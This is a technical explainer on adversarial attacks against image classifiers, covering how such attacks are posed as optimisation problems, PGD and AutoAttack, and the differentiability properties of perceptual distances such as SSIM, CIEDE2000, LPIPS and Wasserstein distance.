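# Adversarial attacks beyond the usual ℓp norms, and what differentiability an optimiser needs to find them

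## How an adversarial attack is posed as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. An adversarial attack is the procedure that finds the alteration. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture as a list of pixel values and return a label, because anyone can check by eye whether the alteration is slight. To run an attack, a researcher first has to define "slight", usually by choosing a distance between images and setting a limit on it. The search then becomes a numerical optimisation problem, with a quantity to maximise or minimise and constraints to satisfy.

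The best-known adversarial attack alters a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. They raised some of the photograph's pixel values by 0.007 and lowered others by the same amount, which is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record on the scale GoogLeNet uses internally. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the figure.

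Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who adds $\varepsilon$ to each pixel value with a positive weight, and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from each one with a negative weight, raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. With 100,000 pixel values, $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the score rises by 7, although no single pixel has changed visibly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

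Models several generations later still have this weakness. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used the same kind of per-pixel limit and got GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to misdescribe pictures, with success rates of up to 97%.

### Two ways to write the problem

Write an image as a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, with correct label $y$. For CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, $n = 3 \times 32 \times 32 = 3072$. The network $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, returns one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. Let $x'$ be the altered image and $d(x, x')$ the chosen distance. In the vocabulary of Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, the max-loss form of the attack is

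$$\max_{x'} \ \ell(y, f_\theta(x')) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^n ,$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker has a fixed budget $\varepsilon$ and does as much damage as possible within it. The distance and the budget together make up the perturbation model, the rule that says which altered inputs the attacker may use. The min-radius form turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction:

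$$\min_{x'} \ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{i \ne y} f^i_\theta(x') \ge f^y_\theta(x'), \quad x' \in [0,1]^n .$$

Here $f^i_\theta$ is the logit for class $i$, so the first constraint requires the logit of some wrong class to be at least as large as that of the correct class. Both forms include the box constraint $x' \in [0,1]^n$. Without it, an optimiser could return a pixel darker than black, which an image file cannot store.

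The min-radius form is the older of the two. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) posed it with Euclidean distance, a target label chosen by the attacker, and the same box constraint.

The max-loss form requires a choice of loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class after a softmax (exponentiate the logits, then divide by their sum). The margin loss is simpler, $\max_{i \ne y} f^i_\theta(x') - f^y_\theta(x')$, and is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the margin loss is −2, $p_y$ is about 0.87 and the cross-entropy is about 0.14. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change the prediction at any input, but here the cross-entropy falls to about two billionths, and its slope becomes so flat that a computer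 may round it to zero.

This happened with a CIFAR-10 model in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). A gradient attack using cross-entropy left 79.67% of test images correctly labelled, while the paper's full set of attacks left 40.22%. Croce and Hein proposed dividing the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that rescaling the logits does not change the loss (in the example it is −0.5 before and after).

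### What each form is for

A model's robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of test pictures it still labels correctly after the max-loss form has been solved for each one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by this number. Bunzel (2026) examined the leaderboard's 186 robust models in *VanillaBench*. The track with the most entries is CIFAR-10 with no pixel value changing by more than 8/255. Its 98 entries average 87.49% accuracy on clean pictures and 53.44% under attack, and one of the strongest reaches 93.6% and 75.28%.

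Nearly all such models come from adversarial training, which puts the max-loss form inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} \ell(y, f_\theta(x')) \Big],$$

with $\Delta(x)$ the set of allowed images around $x$. In practice the trainer attacks the current model, updates the weights on the altered pictures, and repeats. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a cheap version on handwritten digits, where it cut a network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The price is accuracy on clean pictures: on the same CIFAR-10 track, Bunzel puts the average loss at 7.59 percentage points against ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. There is a price in computing time too, because every training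 step contains an attack, so an attack that is acceptable for a one-off test may be far too slow for training.

The min-radius form gives each picture a robustness radius. A picture that the model labels correctly withstands every attack of size $\varepsilon$ exactly when its radius exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the full set of radii gives the robust accuracy at every $\varepsilon$. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$, since the curves of two models can cross. When they moved $\varepsilon$ away from RobustBench's reference value for Euclidean distance, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

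With either form, an altered image that fools the model proves that the radius is no larger than $d(x, x')$. Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a failed search does not prove the model is robust, because the search may have missed such an image. Solving the min-radius form exactly is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, so researchers rely on heuristics for large networks. The robust accuracy they report is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak optimiser makes the model look more robust than it is.

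### Three ways to measure a change

Most attacks measure the change $\delta = x' - x$ by an $\ell_p$ norm, $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. For $p = 1$ this is the sum of the absolute changes, for $p = 2$ it is ordinary Euclidean length, and as $p$ grows without limit it tends to the largest single change, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$. Take a picture with four pixel values and the change $\delta = (0.03, -0.04, 0, 0)$. Then

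$$\|\delta\|_1 = 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07, \quad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016} = 0.05, \quad \|\delta\|_\infty = 0.04 .$$

The three norms differ much more on a real image than on four numbers. If an attacker changes all 3072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is about 0.031, the $\ell_2$ norm about 1.74 and the $\ell_1$ norm about 96. If the attacker changes only one value, from 0 to 1, all three norms equal 1. Common CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$. These budgets allow the first change only under $\ell_\infty$ and the second only under $\ell_1$.

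### Projected gradient descent

The standard method for the max-loss form is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, increases the loss. The gradient of the loss consists of its slopes with respect to each pixel value. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the same backpropagation that trains the network computes it efficiently.

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point in the allowed set.
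2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Take a small step uphill. For $\ell_\infty$ the step moves every pixel by the same amount $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its slope.
4. Project: if the step has left the allowed set, move to the nearest point inside it.
5. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out.

For $\ell_\infty$, the projection simply clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the valid range from 0 to 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, a pixel that has moved from 0.50 to 0.54 goes back to 0.53, and one that has moved from 0.99 to 1.01 goes back to 1. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes a single step of length $\varepsilon$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest change,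 and reports that many small clipped steps do better. A typical current test, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), runs 20 and then 100 steps of length $\varepsilon/10$.

This procedure depends on the projection in step 4, which is simple under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ (although the box complicates it a little for $\ell_2$). Under a general distance, finding the nearest allowed point is itself a constrained optimisation problem, and the allowed set may be non-convex, in which case there may be several nearest points. A thorough evaluation can run a thousand iterations per picture over thousands of pictures, so solving a new optimisation problem at each iteration is impractical. Liang and colleagues conclude that existing PGD methods do not apply to most other distances.

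To test PGD in a setting where it applies, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients. This has held up fairly well for models trained with their method, but it was too optimistic for other defences, because PGD depends on a hand-picked step size and on a loss whose gradient may vanish.

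Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed package of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), one using cross-entropy as its loss and the other the rescaled margin. APGD starts with steps of length $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best image so far. The third attack, FAB, comes from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) and works on the min-radius form for the same three norms. It replaces the boundary between two classes with a flat approximation, projects onto that, and pulls the result back towards the original image. The fourth, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random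 positions and keeps the changes that improve the attack.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model lost only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Using a mixture of attacks matters because one can fail where another succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 model, FAB found no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

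### What "smooth enough" means

Three of those four attacks use gradients, and a gradient need not exist everywhere. For example, the slope of the absolute value $|z|$ jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, so it has no single gradient there. Such a point is called a kink. Kinks are common in attack problems. Many networks use the ReLU activation, $\max(0, z)$, which has one at zero. The margin loss can have one wherever the two highest-scoring wrong classes tie. The $\ell_1$ norm has one wherever any pixel stays unchanged, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm has one wherever two pixels tie for the largest change.

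A function is differentiable almost everywhere if the points where it has no gradient have zero total volume. For $|z|$ the only such point is zero, and a number drawn at random from an interval will practically never be exactly zero. This condition is too weak to guarantee a useful gradient. The sign function satisfies it, but, as Goodfellow and colleagues remarked, its derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, so an optimiser can't use it to choose a direction.

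A function is locally Lipschitz if every point has a neighbourhood in which the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Both $|z|$ and $\sqrt{|z|}$ have a gradient everywhere except at zero, but only $|z|$ is locally Lipschitz, with a multiple of 1. The slope of $\sqrt{|z|}$ is 5 at $z = 0.01$ and 50 at $z = 0.0001$, and it grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero from above, so no fixed multiple is large enough near zero.

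An optimiser also needs a test for when to stop. One option is to stop at a stationary point, where first-order information (the slopes) shows no direction of improvement. For a smooth function without constraints, this means the gradient is zero. That test fails on $|z|$, whose minimum is at zero but whose gradient is −1 or +1 wherever it exists. Gradient descent from 0.25 with steps of 0.1 moves to 0.15, then 0.05, and then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05, so the gradient never becomes small. A more general test collects the slopes found near a point, along with every value between them, and calls the point stationary if this set contains zero. For $|z|$ at zero, the set is the interval from −1 to 1, so the point passes. The Clarke subdifferential makes this definition precise. Even then, a stationary point may be far from the worst image an attacker could find.

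Three norms dominate the field partly because projection takes little compute with them, and nobody claims that they match human eyesight. Mądry and colleagues chose the $\ell_\infty$ ball while calling fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future work, and Zhao describes a norm ball as a statement of the adversary's power, not a complete theory of what looks similar. Liang and colleagues hold that an attack can do without projection and mainly needs the distance to be differentiable almost everywhere. That condition would admit many distances, including some that behave like $\sqrt{|z|}$ near zero. The remaining question is which distances an attack can handle and what properties they must have.

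## Perturbation models outside the usual norms

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that closeness in an ℓp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike: an image can look like the original but lie outside the perturbation budget, or lie within the budget but look different.

Their evidence against necessity is two CIFAR-10 pictures, of a dog and a horse, that another team had shifted and rotated slightly. A person still recognises both animals, but a classifier labelled them "cat" and "truck". The shift and rotation changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each picture, with an $\ell_2$ norm of at least 15.83 and a largest single change of at least 0.87. An attack limited to the common budgets of 0.5 for $\ell_2$ or 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ cannot find such pictures.

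To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 pictures, choosing from ten categories. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures altered to fool a neural network, and the third saw pictures with changes of about the same size, made to fool people as well. The study of the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts changed pixels, used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. A member of the team edited 75 digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's output.

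| Norm and test set | Size of the change | People's accuracy, unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$, MNIST | 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $\ell_2$, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $\ell_\infty$, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The $\ell_0$ result is convincing because changing a few well-placed pixels turns one digit into another, and a model trained to ignore that change would learn the wrong answer. The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ results are weaker evidence about current practice, because their budgets of 6 and 0.1 are, respectively, twelve times and more than three times the common ones. Sharif and colleagues concede that smaller thresholds might make it impossible to fool people. Smaller budgets don't weaken the argument against necessity, since they exclude even more harmless-looking changes.

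Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, reached a similar conclusion without human subjects. Among MNIST digits he found a 3 and a 7 that differ in just 63 of 784 pixels, and a 7 and a 9 that are 19.9 apart in $\ell_1$. Adding uniform noise to a whole image can move it further from the original than a different digit is, in $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$. He added that uniform noise is an unfavourable example, and that $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ can do better on others.

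### Distances and transformations

A researcher who gives up the standard norms can either choose another distance or list the operations an attacker may perform. The allowed images are then, respectively,

$$\{x' : d(x,x') \le \varepsilon\} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \{T_\eta(x) : r(\eta) \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $T_\eta$ is a transformation with adjustable parameters $\eta$, such as a rotation by some angle, and $r$ measures the size of the parameters. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, divide transformations into pixel-wise functions, which act on each pixel separately, and image-wide ones such as rotations.

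When a distance limits the perturbation, the optimiser adjusts the pixels of $x'$ directly, whereas for a transformation it adjusts the parameters $\eta$ of the transformation that produces $x'$. A rotation has a single parameter, so the rotated copies of a CIFAR-10 image form a curve in a 3,072-dimensional space, and almost none of the images close to the original in $\ell_2$ are on it. An attack on the parameters only has to keep $\eta$ within its limits, which can be as simple as clipping an angle to 10 degrees, and never has to project an image.

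A distance is a metric if it is zero only between identical images, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The images within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ form a ball. If the ball is convex, so that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, projection onto it gives a single result.

### Other values of p

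The formula for the $\ell_p$ norm works for any $p$ between 1 and infinity. Liang and colleagues picked 1.5 and 8 as test cases. For the change $\delta = (0.03, -0.04, 0, 0)$, whose $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04,

$$\|\delta\|_{1.5} = (0.03^{1.5} + 0.04^{1.5})^{1/1.5} \approx 0.056, \qquad \|\delta\|_8 = (0.03^8 + 0.04^8)^{1/8} \approx 0.0405 .$$

The balls are convex, but projection onto them mostly has no formula. The slope of the norm with respect to one pixel's change is

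$$\frac{\partial \|\delta\|_p}{\partial \delta_i} = \operatorname{sign}(\delta_i) \left( \frac{|\delta_i|}{\|\delta\|_p} \right)^{p-1} .$$

For finite $p$ above 1, the norm's partial derivative with respect to $\delta_i$ approaches zero continuously as $\delta_i$ does, so an unchanged pixel causes no kink. The norm lacks a gradient only at $\delta = 0$, the original image.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) gives the $\ell_p$ formula only for $p \ge 1$, where it defines a norm. With $p = 1/2$ and two pixels, changing either pixel by 1 has size 1, but changing both by 1 has size $(1 + 1)^2 = 4$. This is more than the sum of the separate sizes, so the triangle inequality fails. The ball of radius 1 contains $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ but not their midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has size 2, so the ball is not convex. Leaving off the outer power $1/p$ restores the triangle inequality,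 but the balls are still not convex. The exponent $p - 1$ in the slope is negative when $p < 1$, so the slope grows without limit as a pixel's change approaches zero.

As $p$ falls to zero, the sum $\sum_i |\delta_i|^p$ tends to the number of values that have changed. Researchers write this count as $\|\delta\|_0$ and often call it a norm, although it isn't one, because doubling every change doesn't double the count. It is a metric, and projecting a perturbation so that it has at most $k$ changes is easy. The projection keeps the $k$ largest changes and undoes the rest, though the limits on pixel values complicate the choice slightly. The gradient is useless because the count is flat except where it jumps.

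Limiting the number of changed pixels is a natural choice when attackers can alter only a few, and this limit remains in use. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, attacked classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Three of their six perturbation models limit the number of changed pixels, one of them together with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. No single norm was the strongest test both on digital images and in print. The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks worked best on the digital images, but after the team printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples, the best attack was $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$, depending on the classifier.

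### Structural similarity and colour difference

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It compares small windows at the same position in two images. If the windows have mean brightness $\mu$ and $\mu'$, variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$, then

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2)} ,$$

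averaged over all windows. The small constants, usually $c_1 = 0.01^2$ and $c_2 = 0.03^2$ for pixels between 0 and 1, prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, and an attack can use $1 - \text{SSIM}$ as its distance.

Suppose a window has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 leaves the pattern intact and gives an SSIM of about 0.98. Adding noise unrelated to the pattern, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, gives the same Euclidean distance but an SSIM of about 0.68.

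For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the formula is a ratio of polynomials with a positive denominator, so it has a gradient everywhere. It is not a metric, because it violates the triangle inequality. The distance between uniform windows of brightness 0.5 and 0.6 is about 0.016, but the distances from 0.5 to 0.55 and from 0.55 to 0.6 add up to only about 0.008.

SSIM can also rate pictures of different subjects as more similar than two versions of the same picture. Sharif and colleagues computed a score of 0.36 for the rotated horse and its original. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, and a portrait of Judi Dench with Daniel Craig's face swapped in scored 0.95 against the original portrait. Noisy copies of the same originals scored lower, at 0.77 and 0.87.

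CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours, and manufacturers use it to check displays and printed materials. A program first converts each pixel to CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and two for colour. It then works out the differences in lightness $\Delta L'$, in chroma (vividness) $\Delta C'$ and in hue $\Delta H'$, and combines them:

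$$\Delta E = \sqrt{ \left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2 + R_T \, \frac{\Delta C'}{S_C} \, \frac{\Delta H'}{S_H} } .$$

The scale factors $S_L$, $S_C$ and $S_H$ depend on the colours themselves, because people notice the same numerical difference more easily in some colours than in others. The last term corrects the formula for blues. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) reports that people generally cannot see a difference below 1, need a close look between 1 and 2, and see it at a glance between 2 and 10. For an attack, Rony and colleagues combine the values of all pixels into one number for the image.

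Those shifting scale factors break the triangle inequality. Black and white are 100 apart, but each is only about 36.5 from the grey halfway between them, so the two shorter distances add up to only about 73. The formula also averages the two colours' hue angles, and this average jumps when the hues are directly opposite each other on the colour wheel. CIEDE2000 is therefore discontinuous, although only on a set of zero volume.

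### LPIPS, from feature maps to one number

SSIM and CIEDE2000 are hand-designed formulas, whereas Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) measures the difference between two images' activations in a neural network trained for another task, usually classification. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS, and *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) adapted it for attacks.

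1. Feed the image into a trained network such as AlexNet, an early image classifier, and record the output of several layers. Layer $l$ gives a grid of $w_l \times h_l$ positions with a list of numbers at each one. Each number in the list belongs to one channel, which responds to one kind of pattern, and the grid of a single channel's values is a feature map.
2. At every position, divide the list by its Euclidean length, so that the new length is 1.
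3. Divide all the numbers in layer $l$ by $\sqrt{w_l h_l}$, so that a layer does not count for more just because its grid is larger.
4. String the numbers from all the layers into one long vector, $\phi(x)$.
5. Do the same for the altered image and take the Euclidean distance:

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 .$$

A small example has one layer with one position and two channels. If the original image produces $(3, 4)$ and the altered one $(4, 3)$, step 2 turns these into $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the distance is $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.04} \approx 0.28$. If the altered image produces $(6, 8)$ instead, step 2 gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ again and the distance is zero. The construction does not rule out two different images at distance zero, so LPIPS is not strictly a metric, although this version does obey the triangle inequality.

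Zhang and colleagues' original definition has no square root. It multiplies each channel by a weight, squares the differences, averages over positions and adds up the layers. They fitted the weights to human judgements, but found that the measure also works well with all weights equal to 1. In that case it is exactly the square of Laidlaw and colleagues' distance. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) also gives LPIPS as a weighted mean squared error. Liang and colleagues keep the square root but omit the division by layer size in step 3. A budget of 0.5 in Laidlaw and colleagues' version corresponds to 0.25 in the squared version and has no fixed equivalent in Liang and colleagues' version, so an LPIPS budget means little unless the formula is known.

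Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 484,000 human judgements. In most of these, people saw a small patch of an image and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. Averaged across six test sets, agreement with people's choices was 63.2% for $\ell_2$, 63.1% for SSIM and 68.9% for AlexNet features without fitted weights. People disagree among themselves, and a typical person would have scored 73.9%, so the AlexNet features closed about half the gap between $\ell_2$ and a person. The test used ordinary distortions such as blur, noise and compression, and did not include images searched for to exploit the measure's weaknesses, as an attacker's would be.

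The ball around an image is not convex because $\phi$ is highly nonlinear, so Laidlaw and colleagues use an approximate projection.

### Wasserstein distance

A picture shifted one pixel to the right looks the same, but all the measures so far compare values position by position, at least in part. Wasserstein distance treats brightness as a quantity of sand, and measures the work of shovelling one picture into the shape of the other. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) scale each image so that its pixels sum to 1 and define

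$$d_W(x, x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = x'_j .$$

Here $\Pi_{ij}$ is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the cost per unit, such as the distance between the two pixels. The constraints require the plan to redistribute all the brightness in the original image so that it produces the altered one. A budget of 0.1 lets an attacker move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 1% by ten pixels.

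Wong and colleagues compare Wasserstein distance with $\ell_\infty$ on a six-pixel image. Shifting the pattern one pixel to the right is a small change in Wasserstein distance but the largest possible change in $\ell_\infty$. Turning every pixel slightly greyer is small in $\ell_\infty$ but large in Wasserstein distance, because brightness must move halfway across the image. With perturbations limited to a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, their attack cut a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%.

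The scaling step left a loophole. A dimmed copy of a picture has the same proportions as the original, so its distance is zero. Hu and colleagues divided every pixel of the MNIST test images by 30, and a model that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of them. Their corrected definition requires the altered image to keep the original's total brightness and to stay between 0 and 1:

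$$\{x' : d_W(x, x') \le \varepsilon, \ \ \|x'\|_1 = \|x\|_1, \ \ 0 \le x' \le 1\} .$$

With a suitable cost, such as the distance between pixels, $d_W$ is a metric between images of equal brightness, and its balls are convex. Projecting onto them still takes a lot of computation, because even computing the distance means solving an optimisation problem. For one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, the plan $\Pi$ has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, or about a million. Wong and colleagues made projection practical by approximating it and moving brightness only to nearby pixels. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the approximate projection returns images well inside the ball, which weakens the attack.

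Fixing the total brightness also complicates the use of gradients. The images with the same total as the original have zero volume in the space of all images, so a property that holds "almost everywhere" in that space can fail on all of them. One remedy is to rescale both images to the same total when comparing them, so that the distance is defined for any image that isn't black, and to impose equal brightness as a separate constraint. The rescaled distance still has kinks where the best plan switches routes.

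### Spatial warps and colour maps

A spatial warp moves the content of a picture. Let $x(u)$ be the colour at position $u$, and let a flow field $f$ say how far from $u$ to look for the new colour:

$$x'(u) = x(u + f(u)) .$$

A rotation with a shift is a flow that depends on three numbers, an angle and two displacements. More flexible warps, such as those in the attack StAdv, let the attacker choose $f$ separately at each pixel, but neighbouring displacements must stay similar so that the picture doesn't tear. The budget applies to $f$, so a one-pixel shift counts as small even if it causes a large $\ell_2$ change in the picture.

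Since $u + f(u)$ usually falls between pixels, the program interpolates between the nearest ones, which creates kinks at the pixels. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, from left to right. The slope of the interpolated value is then 0.3 per pixel just left of the middle pixel and 0.1 just right of it. With no warp, every point $u + f(u)$ sits exactly on a pixel, so an attack that starts from the unwarped picture starts on a kink.

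A colour map leaves the content in place and changes the palette:

$$x'(u) = g(x(u)), \qquad \|g(c) - c\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every colour } c .$$

The same function $g$ applies to every pixel, so two pixels that start out the same shade of red still match afterwards. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with the same budget could lighten one and darken the other. The colour map is therefore more restrictive, and a researcher can use a larger $\varepsilon$ before the picture looks wrong. One way to build $g$ is to choose new values for a coarse grid of colours and interpolate between them. The new pixels then depend linearly on the chosen values, so the colour map adds no non-differentiable points. ReColorAdv, which Laidlaw and colleagues include in their tests, is an attack of this kind.

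An attacker may also combine models, for example a small rotation followed by a small $\ell_\infty$ change. Sharif and colleagues warn that combining models doesn't automatically fix the mismatch between these similarity tests and what looks similar to people. Requiring an image to pass both tests still rejects any lookalike that fails one, and requiring it to pass only one still accepts any image that wrongly passes either.

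### The families compared

The table describes each family without the limits on pixel values, unless otherwise noted. LPIPS also has kinks inside its network if the network uses ReLU activations.

| Perturbation model | True metric? | Convex ball? | Cheap projection? | Where a gradient is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_p$, $1 < p < \infty$ | Yes | Yes | Formula for $p = 2$; otherwise mostly a numerical search | At the original image |
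| $\ell_p$, $0 < p < 1$ | No; yes without the outer power | No | No general formula | Wherever a pixel is unchanged; slopes grow without limit nearby |
| $\ell_0$ | Yes | No | Yes: keep the largest changes | Wherever a pixel is unchanged; zero elsewhere |
| $1 - \text{SSIM}$ | No | Not in general | No | Nowhere, for pixels between 0 and 1 |
| CIEDE2000 | No | Not in general | No | For a single pixel: at identical colours, and at jumps between opposite hues |
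| LPIPS, Euclidean form | Not strictly: different images can be at distance zero | No | No; approximations exist | At the original image, in general, and where all channels at a position are zero |
| Wasserstein | Yes, for equal brightness and a suitable cost | Yes, for equal brightness | No; approximations exist | At the original image and where the best plan switches |
| Spatial warps | Not a distance | Not in general | Yes, if the parameters have simple limits | Where a reading point crosses a pixel, including at zero warp |
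| Colour maps | Not a distance | Yes, for a linear grid | Yes: clip the grid values | Nowhere, for a linear grid |

$\ell_2$ is the only distance in the table with both a convex ball and a simple formula for projection. Most of the distances have a gradient at nearly every image, but several of these have none at the original image.

### Why LPIPS has no gradient at the starting image

Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes of $\phi$ at the original image $x$, with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. For a small change $\delta$, the features change by about $J\delta$, so

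$$d(x, x + \delta) = \|\phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x)\|_2 \approx \|J\delta\|_2 .$$

Moving from $x$ by $\alpha$ in a fixed direction $v$ gives a distance of about $|\alpha| \, \|Jv\|_2$. If $\|Jv\|_2 = 2$, a step of 0.01 forwards or backwards gives a distance of about 0.02. The slope is therefore +2 on one side of $x$ and −2 on the other, the same kink that $|z|$ has at zero. The distance can have a gradient at $x$ only if $Jv = 0$ for every $v$, meaning that no small change to any pixel affects the features to first order. This can happen, for instance in a network whose units have all switched off, but it is not the normal case. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same linear growth to work out how far to move for a step of a given LPIPS size.

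The chain rule runs into the same problem. At an altered image $x'$, with $J'$ the matrix of slopes there, the gradient is

$$\nabla d = J'^{\top} \, \frac{\phi(x') - \phi(x)}{\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2} ,$$

and at $x' = x$ the fraction is zero divided by zero. Depending on how the programmer has coded the square root, software may return zero or an error value that spoils every later step.

Liang and colleagues' condition of differentiability almost everywhere allows the gradient to be undefined at this single point, but every attack that starts from the unaltered image encounters that point.

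A kink in the distance at the original image matters more in the min-radius form of the problem than in the max-loss form. In the max-loss form, the original image lies well inside the budget, so an attack that penalises only distances above the budget doesn't need the distance's slope there. In the min-radius form, the attack minimises the distance itself and needs its slope from the first step. Rony and colleagues' attack solves the min-radius form and starts exactly at the original image, so for a distance with this kink, its first step depends on what the software returns for zero over zero.

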